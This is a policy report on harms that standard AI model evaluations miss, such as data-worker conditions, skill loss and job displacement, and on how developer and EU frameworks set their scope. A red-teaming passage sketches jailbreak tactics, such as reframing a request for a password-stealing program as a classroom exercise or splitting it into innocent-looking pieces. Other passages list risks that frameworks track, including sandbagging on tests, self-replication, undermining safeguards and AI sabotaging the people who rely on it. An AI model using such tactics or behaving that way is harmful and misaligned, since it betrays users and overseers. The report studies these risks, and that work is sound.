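# Harms that standard AI model evaluations miss, and how to measure them

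## What standard model evaluations measure, and what an externality is

Before a company releases an artificial intelligence (AI) model, its staff, and sometimes outside testers, try to find out what the model can do and what harm it could cause. Standard evaluation usually consists of benchmarks, red-teaming and dangerous-capability tests, all of which examine the text, code and computer actions a model produces. These tests seldom detect harm that reaches people by another route, such as poor conditions for the people who label training data and moderate content, slow effects on users, loss of skill, and job displacement. Economists call a cost that a transaction leaves out an "externality", and the concept helps explain why these four harms go unmeasured.

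"Evaluation" has no settled meaning. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), a study of how companies and outsiders test large general-purpose models, drew on interviews with 16 experts. Some used the word only for tests of a model and its outputs, while others included studies of how a model affects users or society once it is in use. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) defines evaluation broadly, as measuring an AI system's performance or its impact. *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* (Manheim) describes overlapping approaches that range from economic modelling to red-teaming. A company that has tested only a model and its outputs can therefore truthfully report that it evaluated the model at length, while knowing nothing about any of the four harms.

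### Testing a model before release

In this invented example, a company is about to release a coding assistant, a model that writes and repairs software at a programmer's request. Its engineers start with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. They give the assistant 500 programming problems, run each program it writes against hidden checks, and count the passes. The assistant solves 480 problems, or 96 percent, in an afternoon.

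That is an excellent score, and the company can use it to compare its product with its rivals'. The score is harder to interpret in absolute terms. Manheim points out that a comparison with human scores depends on whether the humans were experts or undergraduates, and on how long they had. The problems may also have been in the training data, which the Ada Lovelace Institute likens to seeing the exam paper before the exam.

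In red-teaming, testers try to make the model produce harmful or forbidden output. For example, a tester might ask the coding assistant for a program that steals passwords. If it refuses, she presents the request as a classroom exercise, then splits it into innocent-looking pieces, and records whether the assistant complies with any version. Attempts like these to get past a model's restrictions are called jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats static jailbreaks separately from those that unfold over several turns of conversation.

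Dangerous-capability tests cover a smaller set of severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Testers often use harmless stand-ins. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of one such test, in which Sequitur Research examined how much laboratory work GPT-6.2 Astra could do alone. The model had to modify the DNA of three benign organisms in simulation and then design a way to validate its first findings.

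Outside testers work to a tight schedule, but standard evaluations can still find the kinds of faults they test for and get them fixed before a model is released. According to the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access to the model on October 26, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered a final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17. During testing, SecureBio found that an early variant, with its outer layer of biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused all of them.

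Developers report the results in a system card, the document they publish with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers tests for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The card for GPT-6 Astra also covers health questions, factual errors, deception of users, and how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning, and it includes contributions from outside evaluators. Anthropic's cards cover similar topics. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through one with chapters ranging from biological threats and cybersecurity to an assessment of the model's welfare.

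These varied tests share three features. They examine the model's output, each one takes minutes or hours even if the whole campaign takes weeks, and the only people present are testers. This holds even when the subject is users' wellbeing. For its mental-health benchmarks on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used simulated users. The company also checked the model on cases that real users had flagged for errors, but it graded the answers and did not track what happened to the people who received them.

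Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) warn in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* that evaluation work with hateful and sensitive material can cause testers serious psychological harm. The model's score doesn't reflect this harm, so it is a small example of the harms that standard evaluations miss.

### Externalities, pecuniary externalities and internalities

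An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who is not party to the transaction that causes it. The standard example is pollution. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010), an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, sets out the reasoning. A factory owner weighs the factory's private costs, which are the costs it pays itself, such as wages and fuel. Neighbours put up with smoke and higher medical bills, and nearby hotels lose guests. The social cost is the private costs plus these losses. Because the owner pays only part of the social cost, the factory produces more than it would if the owner had to pay all of it.

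Economists have proposed two main remedies. In 1920 Arthur Pigou suggested taxing polluters by an amount equal to the harm they do to others. In 1960 Ronald Coase argued that the parties could sometimes resolve the problem by bargaining, provided that property rights are clear, transaction costs are low and neither side knows much more than the other. Both remedies require information about the harm. A government cannot set Pigou's tax without estimating how large the harm is, and people who do not know what harm a product does them cannot bargain over it.

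A pecuniary externality is an effect on others that works only through market prices or wages. For example, when city-dwellers buy second homes in a village, house prices rise and young villagers can no longer afford to stay. In the textbook case, buyers lose what sellers gain, so some economists don't consider the effect a true externality. But the gains and losses need not cancel when markets are incomplete, for instance when people cannot insure themselves against the change. Even when they cancel in total, some people end up worse off.

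An internality is a cost that users impose on their future selves and do not take into account when they choose. *Regulating Internalities* (Allcott and Sunstein, 2015) gives a simple mathematical definition. Let *v* be the value a person actually gets from a purchase, *p* its price and *b* a bias. An unbiased person buys when *v* > *p*, while a biased person buys when *d* > *p*, where *d* = *v* − *b* is the value they perceive when choosing.

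Suppose the coding assistant costs a programmer $20 a month and feels worth $30 to her, but also erodes her skills, a loss of $15 a month that she overlooks. Then *v* is 15, *d* is 30 and *b* is −15. She subscribes and is $5 worse off every month. If the $15 loss fell on somebody else, the calculation would be the same as for the polluting factory, which is why Allcott and Sunstein call internalities externalities that people impose on themselves.

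The concept of an internality is contentious because officials could use it to justify overruling people's choices. Whitman (2006), writing for the Cato Institute, described it as a new argument for paternalistic policy. Allcott and Sunstein try to limit this danger by giving most weight to choices that are well informed, considered and active, and to long-run choices over impulsive ones. On their account, evidence that a skill has declined does not by itself show harm. A programmer who knows that she will forget how to write database queries by hand, and is glad to be rid of the chore, has suffered no internality.

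The rest of this report uses "externality" broadly, to mean any harm that is not counted in the evaluated transaction, whoever bears it. Weidinger and colleagues also use the word for unintended effects on the person using an AI system. The broad definition suits evaluators because what matters to them is that the harm is missing from the results. Economists may find it loose, and it is too loose for choosing remedies.

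### The coding assistant's uncounted costs

While the company was building the assistant, contract workers rated thousands of its draft answers and removed abusive material from its training text. If the contractor paid them by the task and offered no counselling, they bore the harm months before anyone ran the benchmark. The finished program would pass the same hidden checks if they had been well paid and well looked after. These data workers are third parties to the deal between the company and its customers, but they have contracts of their own, and one could argue that their wages already compensate them. The strength of that argument depends on their bargaining position, that is, on whether they knew what they would be looking at and could afford to refuse. Solaiman and colleagues note that precarious employment can keep such workers from even documenting bad conditions.

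Slow effects on users start after a model is released. Over several months, a programmer starts asking the assistant questions she used to ask colleagues. She may become lonelier, or come to trust its answers more than she should. Each exchange is courteous and useful, so a red-teamer reading any one of them would find nothing to report. Weidinger and colleagues mention a hypothesis that isolation from overuse of technology may appear only after frequent exposure, and in the time between a user's interactions, which no transcript covers. Most of the harm falls on her, which makes it an internality if she overlooks it, but a colleague who relied on her company is harmed too.

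Skill loss comes in two forms. An experienced programmer may lose the ability to trace a fault by hand (skill atrophy), while a trainee who has always had the assistant may never acquire it (impaired skill formation). Either can stay hidden for years, until the assistant is unavailable or wrong when it matters. This too is largely an internality, though it also affects anyone who depends on the skill, such as a hospital whose booking system has failed. The benchmark doesn't detect this loss because it tests the assistant alone, not how well the programmer works without it. A high score could even go with a greater loss, since people have less reason to practise what a machine does reliably.

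Displacement takes longest to appear and can affect people who may never have used the product. After firms adopt the assistant, some hire fewer junior programmers, and wages fall for those still looking for work. Other firms use it to take on projects they couldn't afford before, and hire more. The assistant may write the same code in both cases, so a benchmark can indicate which tasks it can do, but the effect on jobs depends on what employers and their customers decide. Economists dispute whether this harm is strictly an externality, because it works through wages and because cheaper software benefits other people.

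### Three layers, and a second way to divide them

Weidinger and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, distinguish three layers at which an evaluation could look for these harms. At the *capability* layer, evaluators study the AI system and its technical parts, including outputs and training data. Standard evaluation is almost entirely at this layer. At the *human-interaction* layer, evaluators study the people who use the system or are exposed to its outputs, which they can do through experiments, surveys or long-term observation. At the *systemic* layer, they study society, the economy and the natural environment.

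Their running example is false information. A capability test can measure how often a model gets facts wrong. Whether readers believe the errors depends on who they are and how the product presents its answers, so measuring belief requires studying readers. Whether public trust in the news then suffers depends on factors such as the strength of fact-checking institutions. Each layer adds context that the one before it lacks. Evaluators can work on all the layers at once, although systemic effects are hard to isolate and may remain unknown until after release. Some systemic effects are too small to detect in any single user and become visible only across a population. When the team surveyed existing evaluations in 2023, most were at the capability layer.

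The guide by Solaiman and colleagues, which grew out of workshops with experts from industry, universities, government and civil society, instead uses two categories. The first covers what an evaluator can assess in a *base system*, meaning a model and its components before anyone has settled on an application. The second covers what an evaluator can assess only among people and in society. The two schemes place the four harms as follows. Skill loss goes where each scheme puts over-reliance on AI, the harm most similar to it.

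| Harm | Kind of cost | Layer in Weidinger and colleagues | Side of the line in Solaiman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions of data workers | Externality | Human interaction | Base system |
| Slow effects on users | Mostly internality | Human interaction | People and society |
| Skill loss | Mostly internality | Human interaction | People and society |
| Job displacement | Pecuniary externality, disputed | Systemic | People and society |

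The classifications in the first row differ without conflicting, because they use different criteria. Weidinger and colleagues sort harms by whom or what the evaluator examines, and learning about harm to data workers requires surveying or interviewing them. Solaiman and colleagues sort by whether the evaluator must know how people will use the model, which is unnecessary for data work. Tests of the coding assistant's code would not reveal the raters' working conditions. But even if no customer had used the product, its developer could state on the day of release what the raters earned, what instructions they had, how much disturbing material they saw in a session and whether they could get psychological support.

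## How evaluation frameworks decide which harms are in scope

Developers of the most advanced models write safety frameworks, which set out in advance which dangers they will test for and what they will do if a test comes out badly. A research team may still study a harm outside the framework, but the company has not promised to hold back a release because of it. The four harms fall outside OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks because of how the companies define severity, speed and cause. Neither company excludes them by name, so readers have to apply the definitions to find the gap.

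### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, deals with capabilities of advanced models that could create new risks of severe harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills thousands of people or does them "grave injury", or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria, which it drew up partly with Meta's framework in mind:

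- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: evaluators can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat model, meaning an account of who or what does the damage and how, leads to harm above the severity bar.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale or cost without frontier AI, using tools like those of 2021.
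- Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome happens, people feel the severe harm immediately, or no feasible measure can put it right.

The three areas that currently qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and OpenAI commits not to deploy it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI also requires safeguards during its development.

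OpenAI also keeps a list of Research Categories for capabilities that do not meet the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. It commits to studying these capabilities and developing ways to measure them. The five categories are long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. None concerns users' wellbeing, skills or jobs.

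OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would "evolve" the framework, but according to the November system card for GPT-6.2, it still tests for the same three tracked areas. The company acknowledges that its bar for including a harm is high. It says it set the bar there so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its wider safety work covers many lesser harms.

### Applying the criteria to the four harms

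The verdicts in this table are our own reading of OpenAI's published wording, and a reasonable reader could dispute several of them. A risk has to meet all five criteria, so a single "no" excludes it.

| Harm | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions of data workers | No | No | Arguable | No | Arguable |
| Slow effects on users | Yes | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | No |
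| Skill loss | Yes | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | No |
| Job displacement | Yes | Arguable | Yes, if lost wages count | Arguable | No |

Harm to data workers does not meet the criteria, because they apply to what a model can do and this harm comes from making the model. A rater who develops trauma from reading violent text would have developed it even if the finished model had turned out useless. For the same reason, no capability test could track the harm, although a survey of the workers could. The harm is also not net new, since people were moderating disturbing material for social media companies well before 2021. Whether it is severe enough is less clear, because the number of people affected might reach the thousands if "grave injury" includes serious psychological injury.

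For slow effects on users, severity depends on a rate that nobody has established. Even a very rare harm can be severe in total. If a chatbot has 500 million users and contributes to a grave injury in one out of every 100,000, that is 5,000 people, which is above OpenAI's threshold. The speed criterion is harder to meet, because dependence and loneliness build up over months, and someone who notices them can change her habits. Deaths are an exception because they are irremediable however slowly the events leading to them unfolded, so the "no" in the last column is open to challenge for the worst cases.

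Skill loss also fails the speed criterion. A programmer who has forgotten how to trace a fault by hand can practise again. That conclusion seems weaker for a whole profession, because once the last people with a skill have retired, there may be nobody left to teach it. Skill loss would meet the severity threshold only if something further happened, such as a long AI outage during which engineers could no longer keep an essential service running. One can describe that pathway, which is all that "plausible" requires, but it's much less certain than the skill loss itself.

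Job displacement comes closest to meeting OpenAI's threshold of "hundreds of billions" of dollars in economic damage. If two million people each lose $50,000 a year for two years, they lose $200 billion in total, which is enough if the phrase is read literally. Economists who regard displacement as a pecuniary externality would object that customers and employers gain some or all of what the workers lose. OpenAI does not define "economic damage" precisely enough to settle whether these losses count.

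Even if the wages count, displacement still has to meet the speed criterion. The $200 billion accumulates slowly, through thousands of separate decisions by employers, although one could argue that displacement is fast because a worker feels a layoff on the day it happens. Governments also have remedies, such as unemployment insurance and retraining, though these are imperfect. A very large harm can therefore meet the size criterion and still be out of scope because it arrives slowly and could in principle be repaired.

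Displacement is easier to measure than the "measurable" column suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic already measure whether AI can replace their own researchers and engineers. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research is whether its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The companies measure this because automated research could speed up AI progress dangerously. The same kind of test would work for bookkeepers or translators, though it would measure only whether a model could do the job.

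OpenAI's treatment of self-improvement also suggests that it applies the criteria with some leeway. It tracks this area because very fast progress could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". It gave more weight to the possibility that the harm would be sudden and irreversible than to its vagueness.

Dropping the speed criterion would therefore allow three of the four harms into scope, if OpenAI also accepted imperfect tests for them. Harm to data workers would still be excluded, because a framework organised around capabilities doesn't cover harm done in building a model. A developer would need a separate rule for that harm.

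### Single incidents and catastrophes

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document to show how it complies with new laws. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. One of the laws, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), requires frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, as Anthropic explained when it published its own compliance document. SB 53 sets numerical thresholds for a catastrophe, and OpenAI adopted matching ones.

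OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines systemic risk to include the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to over $1 billion in property damages or losses, "arising from a single incident". This threshold is far lower than the Preparedness Framework's, by a factor of at least 200 in dollars. Slow harms might easily exceed it in total, but it counts only the harm from a single incident.

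They don't, because of the last four words. Suppose a product causes losses *h*₁, *h*₂, …, *h*ₙ in *n* separate incidents, and let *T* be the threshold of $1 billion. Under a rule about total damage, the harm is in scope when

*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ > *T*.

Under a single-incident rule, it is in scope only when the largest individual loss exceeds *T*:

max(*h*₁, *h*₂, …, *h*ₙ) > *T*.

If a coding assistant eroded the skills of 10 million programmers, at a loss of $500 each, the total would be $5 billion, five times the $1 billion threshold. The harm would still be out of scope, however many programmers were affected, because the largest single loss would be $500. A single cyberattack that destroyed $1.1 billion of property would be in scope, although it would do less than a quarter as much damage. Similarly, if a product contributed to 600 deaths in a year, one at a time and in different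 places, no single incident would come near the threshold of 50 deaths.

Almost any widely used product could count as a potential catastrophe if its release were treated as the incident that caused all the later losses, and the word "single" would then add nothing to the definition. Displacement may also fall outside the definition because lost wages are not property damage. OpenAI does introduce the figures with the word "including", so its definition of severe harm may be somewhat wider than the numbers. In practice the company applies it to four categories: cyber offence, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, or CBRN), harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

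Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risk. It uses the term in its plain sense, for the most severe potential harms, and sets no numerical threshold. It gives existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. Anthropic leaves statutory thresholds, such as SB 53's, to separate compliance documents.

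Mass unemployment might destabilise a global system, so the definition could cover displacement more easily than a single-incident rule could. But none of Anthropic's four thresholds covers it. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings (systems that might sabotage the people relying on them), and one concerns automated research. Anthropic writes that catastrophic risks are not the only ones it considers important, and it assigns other concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. Anthropic (2026) logs several revisions from March to May to the policy that sets the thresholds. They mostly changed thresholds, outside review and reporting channels, and none widened the policy's scope.

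Anthropic says it wants the benefits of its models to exceed their harms to the world, and it promises Risk Reports that explain why it thinks a model's benefits justify its risks. If faster office work counts as a benefit but only catastrophes count as risks, the balance will look better than it is. A fair comparison would also count the displacement of office workers as a harm.

### How the EU came to name four risks

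The European Union started from a broader definition. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how they can show they comply. The European Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting, which took nine months, according to the chairs' statement in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter*.

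The list of risks changed between drafts. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) cautioned that even the parts left unchanged might still change. The drafters revised the commitments again after feedback and presented the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as the basis for the last round. By then, the code had a short list of risks that every provider had to assess and a separate, longer list that providers were to consider.

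Civil-society groups and legislators objected in March 2025. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), legislators protested to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, against using a code to "reinterpret and narrow down a legal text" they had agreed on. They described the possible consequences if the largest providers let their models spread illegal content, help foreign powers interfere in elections or contribute to discrimination. They argued that risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy were the foundations of the Act. Part of their complaint was that a group of appointed experts had no business narrowing a scope that Parliament and the member states had settled in law.

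The drafters' reply focused on downstream providers, the companies that build products on somebody else's model. This argument has considerable merit for some harms. For example, whether a model discriminates against job applicants depends heavily on how a recruitment firm uses it, and the firm can test its own product on its own applicants.

The reply works less well for the harms that standard evaluations miss. When people grow dependent on a chatbot, the company that made the model often runs the chatbot too, so there is no downstream provider to address the problem. Displacement does happen downstream, but across so many firms that none of them sees the total. Data workers are upstream of the model, so a company that buys access to the finished model can't easily find out how the people who rated its answers were treated, let alone improve their conditions.

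The final text is a compromise. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four specified risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also identify other systemic risks that their model could pose to public health, safety and fundamental rights, and repeat the process until every identified risk is at an acceptable level. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that Appendix 1.1 lists broad types of risk, including risks to public health and to society, while Appendix 1.4 lists the four specified risks. For each risk it identifies, a provider must develop scenarios of how the harm could occur in the real world.

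Appendix 1.1 could cover most of the harms that OpenAI's criteria exclude. A provider could treat slow effects on users as a risk to public health, and displacement or widespread skill loss as a risk to society. Harms to data workers again fit poorly, because the provider is looking for risks that arise from the model. The weakness is that the provider decides whether to identify any risks beyond the four.

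The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) made a similar complaint after the Code was final. It welcomed the references to democratic processes and harmful manipulation but found them too vague, and noted that the specific list mentions democracy only as part of manipulation. Displacement is covered even less, since it has no connection with any of the four named risks.

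The frameworks that two signatories have published so far support this worry. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly as its public summary for the EU, and it covers the four categories that the Code names. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 for SB 53 and other regulations, and describes it as covering the same four: cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage and loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Either company may have considered other risks privately and judged them unimportant, but neither has added a category to its public list in response to the duty to look further.

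Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the rules, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, so regulators have not yet had to specify how thoroughly a provider must look for harms.

### Persuasion, in and out of scope

Whether a framework covers a harm can depend on how it defines severe harm. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a beta published in 2023, tracked persuasion alongside weapons, cybersecurity and model autonomy. Version 2 removed persuasion altogether rather than moving it to the Research Categories. OpenAI said that persuasion risks do not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of them need society-wide solutions. It said it would address them through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations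 of influence operations.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compared developers' frameworks and found that Google DeepMind's, which is built around capability thresholds, included harmful manipulation among its misuse risks, alongside cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. OpenAI had considered much the same ability in much the same kind of model and left it out. The difference seems to come from the companies' criteria rather than the science of persuasion, since OpenAI had adopted criteria that persuasion fails and Google DeepMind had not.

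OpenAI then returned to persuasion because EU law names harmful manipulation as one of four risks. Its Frontier Governance Framework has a brief section on manipulation. The framework describes three tiers of capability for cyber offence, CBRN weapons and loss of control, with examples of what a model at each tier can do, but it sets no tiers for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says it is at an early stage of working out how to assess the risk. It also suggests that monitoring after release may suit the problem better than testing a model beforehand.

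That suggestion is sensible but incomplete. An influence operation needs fake accounts, a way of reaching people and an audience willing to believe it, and testing the model alone reveals none of these. Much the same is true of dependence and skill loss. These limits are a reason to measure after release, and a company that accepts this should say what it will measure, in whom, and what result would make it act. OpenAI names post-deployment monitoring but doesn't answer those questions for manipulation.

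The return of persuasion also covers slow effects on users less well than one might hope. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. A lonely person who comes to prefer a chatbot's company to her friends' has not been manipulated in this sense, because nobody planned the change and the chatbot may never have told her anything false.

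### Testing the case for a narrow scope

Companies may have commercial reasons for leaving some harms untested, but there is also a serious argument for doing so, based on focus, clear thresholds, and the power to stop a release.

One argument for a narrow scope is that a team with a few weeks before launch should spend them on dangers that could kill thousands of people, because it can't test for everything properly. This is persuasive if another process catches the other harms, and to some degree one does. OpenAI ran its mental-health simulations on GPT-6 Astra outside the preparedness part of its testing, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports on user wellbeing separately from the evaluations under its scaling policy. But these tests cover only a model's replies and leave out effects on people's skills and jobs. Neither framework ties their results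 to a release decision as it does for weapons tests.

Clear thresholds matter because a company under pressure to launch can argue its way around a vague one. OpenAI can describe what it means for a model to help a novice make a known pathogen, but it would struggle to say how much loneliness is too much. Vagueness alone is a poor reason for leaving a harm out, however, because the risks already in the frameworks are often vague too. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. In February 2026 it reported that ruling out one of its research-automation thresholds was becoming harder, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. OpenAI labels most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. Both companies still keep these risks in scope, and OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold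 when it could not rule that out.

The power to stop a release is the best argument of the three, and events in 2026 support it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of version 2, had pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. The framework said only that development of a model at that level should halt until the company had specified adequate safeguards. The question became practical in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold and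 expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first, and required stronger safeguards for release. Because of the incident, it is hard to say how much of the delay the framework alone caused. Some Astra training continued under stricter security, although the written rule seems to call for a complete halt. Even so, a narrow rule with a definite threshold helped slow a very expensive project, and it is hard to imagine a finding about users' loneliness doing that.

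This power is limited even for the risks it covers. OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendations of its internal safety group. The company may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it must announce the change publicly, avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic no longer promises to meet its most ambitious safety recommendations regardless of what competitors do. Adding dozens of social harms to rules like these could well weaken them, because a company that expected to break its own rules at every launch would soon rewrite them.

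Stopping a release would be poorly suited to most slow harms. For a weapons risk, OpenAI can add filters, test whether they hold and then release the model. But filters can't stop employers from hiring fewer junior programmers, and OpenAI couldn't find out whether employers will do so by holding the model back for a month.

All of this supports keeping a narrow list of reasons to stop a release, but gives much less support to a narrow list of things to measure. OpenAI's own framework separates the two. For risks in its Research Categories, OpenAI commits to studying the risk, building better tests and sharing summaries of the findings where feasible, before it has settled on any threshold. Job displacement would be a natural candidate because it could plausibly contribute to harm on the scale OpenAI cares about, and it misses the framework's criteria mainly because the harm isn't fast enough.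 OpenAI or an outside body could start counting displaced jobs before OpenAI decided what level of unemployment should block a launch.

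## How to check what an evaluation report leaves out

A safety framework shows which harms a company has promised to test for. To learn what the company reported about a particular model, someone has to read the public documents on that model and note what is missing. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) did this for 186 model releases. The procedure below adapts their method to the four harms.

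### A five-step procedure

1. List and define the harms before opening any document. A reader who starts with the system card tends to adopt its headings, and it is easy to forget a harm that has no heading.
2. Choose one release and collect every public document about it, including the system card, technical report, blog posts, later updates and outside evaluations. Note the date of the search.
3. Score each harm for how much detail the documents give.
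4. Record who ran each test and who published the result.
5. For every low score, ask who has the missing information or could collect it.

The scores run from 0 to 3. Suppose an auditor is looking for evidence on skill loss in the documents about the coding assistant.

| Score | What the documents contain | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing on the subject | None |
| 1 | A vague mention | "We monitor how the assistant affects programmers' skills." |
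| 2 | A concrete result with little about the method | After three months, users scored 12 percent lower on a test without the assistant. |
| 3 | Enough detail to understand and judge the result | The same result, with the number of programmers, the comparison group, the test and the study's limits. |

Some rules keep the scores comparable. Models from one family that a company releases together count as one release, while a new version with its own documents counts separately. An experiment counts once, even if a web page, a paper and a leaderboard all present it. Reuel and colleagues would also give a 0 to a developer that said it had not run a test, although they found no such case. Someone auditing a single model would do better to record such a statement separately, because it is more informative than silence.

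It helps to have two people score the same documents. Sixteen volunteers scored documents for Reuel and colleagues, and the first version of the paper included no formal check of whether they agreed. For the 2026 revision, pairs of volunteers independently scored 390 items and gave the same score to 333 of them (85 percent). Only 15 pairs of scores differed by more than one point. The scale therefore seems fairly reliable, at least when people with a background in AI research use it.

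First-party and third-party evidence can be hard to tell apart. When a developer summarises an outside test in its own system card, outsiders ran the test but the company chose what to publish. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods. Evaluators such as METR and Irregular sometimes publish more themselves, so their own reports are worth checking. Third parties may also have their own interests. For example, Reuel and colleagues count a developer's test of a rival's model as third-party evidence.

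A shared format would make the documents easier to collect. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes one that would combine model reporting, test-run data and benchmark descriptions. It is meant as a permissive standard rather than a prescriptive checklist, so an auditor would still need a separate list of harms.

### The audit of 186 releases

Reuel and colleagues searched between July and October 2025 and found 186 release reports from 54 organisations, along with 248 later sources such as peer-reviewed papers and leaderboards. They scored these on bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of people who prepare data and moderate content. In the revised version of the paper, first-party reports average 0.77 out of 3 and third-party evaluations average 2.64.

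Part of that gap comes from the scoring method. Each release report gets a score in all seven categories, including a 0 for every subject it omits, which makes 186 × 7 = 1,302 scores. An outside study appears to get a score only for subjects it covers, so a paper about bias isn't marked down for leaving out energy use. When the team searched for outside studies, it also kept only peer-reviewed papers, which favours careful write-ups.

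The developers' own later publications offer a rough check. The team found 191 first-party evaluations that came out after a model's release, which brings the first-party total to 1,493. The averages it gives for each type of organisation imply that release reports alone scored about 0.56. If the 0.77 combines both groups, the later evaluations averaged about

(1,493 × 0.77 − 1,302 × 0.56) ÷ 191 ≈ 2.2.

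That is not far below the outsiders' 2.64. It suggests that developers who study one of these subjects write it up almost as thoroughly as outsiders do, and that most of the gap comes from subjects missing from release reports.

The team also ran a regression that controlled for the year, the type of organisation and whether the model was open. In six of the seven categories, first-party reports still had much lower odds of a higher score, by a factor of about 9 to 106 (log-odds ratios of −2.22 to −4.66). But the regression uses the same scores, so it may well have the same imbalance. For data and moderation labour, there was too little outside evidence for a firm estimate.

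That seventh category matters most here because it is the only one of the four harms that the team scored. Only 15 of the 186 release reports, or 8 percent, mentioned data and moderation labour. Those reports came from Google, Cohere, OpenAI, Alibaba, Ai2 and BigScience, and their scores averaged about 1.5, between a vague mention and a bare result. Outsiders had published almost nothing to supply the missing information.

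Sensitive content, such as hate speech, got the most consistent attention. One academic the team interviewed said that companies concentrate on toxic output because they worry about their reputation. A model that insults a customer can quickly embarrass its developer, but few customers will learn how much the labellers were paid.

### How environmental reporting declined

Developers can also stop reporting a cost that they used to report. Reuel and colleagues give average scores for environmental costs by quarter. Weighting each quarter by its number of releases gives these yearly averages:

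| Year of release | Releases | Average score for environmental costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 |
| 2025, first three quarters | 47 | 0.23 |

The team dates the decline from the third quarter of 2023, but its figures show a steep fall before then and another in 2025. New developers that publish little could have pulled the averages down, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the team also found declines within individual companies. It describes a similar change in Meta's reporting on bias, which was strong for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 but consisted of vague mentions by the company's latest release in the sample.

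The figure for 2025 may still improve, since environmental information about Google's Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large appeared six months to a year and a half after those models came out. But many customers have already chosen a model by the time such late information appears.

An auditor should compare a system card with the developer's earlier cards as well as with its rivals' cards. If every company drops a subject at about the same time, comparing rivals' cards won't reveal the omission.

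### Hard to measure, or unwelcome to publish

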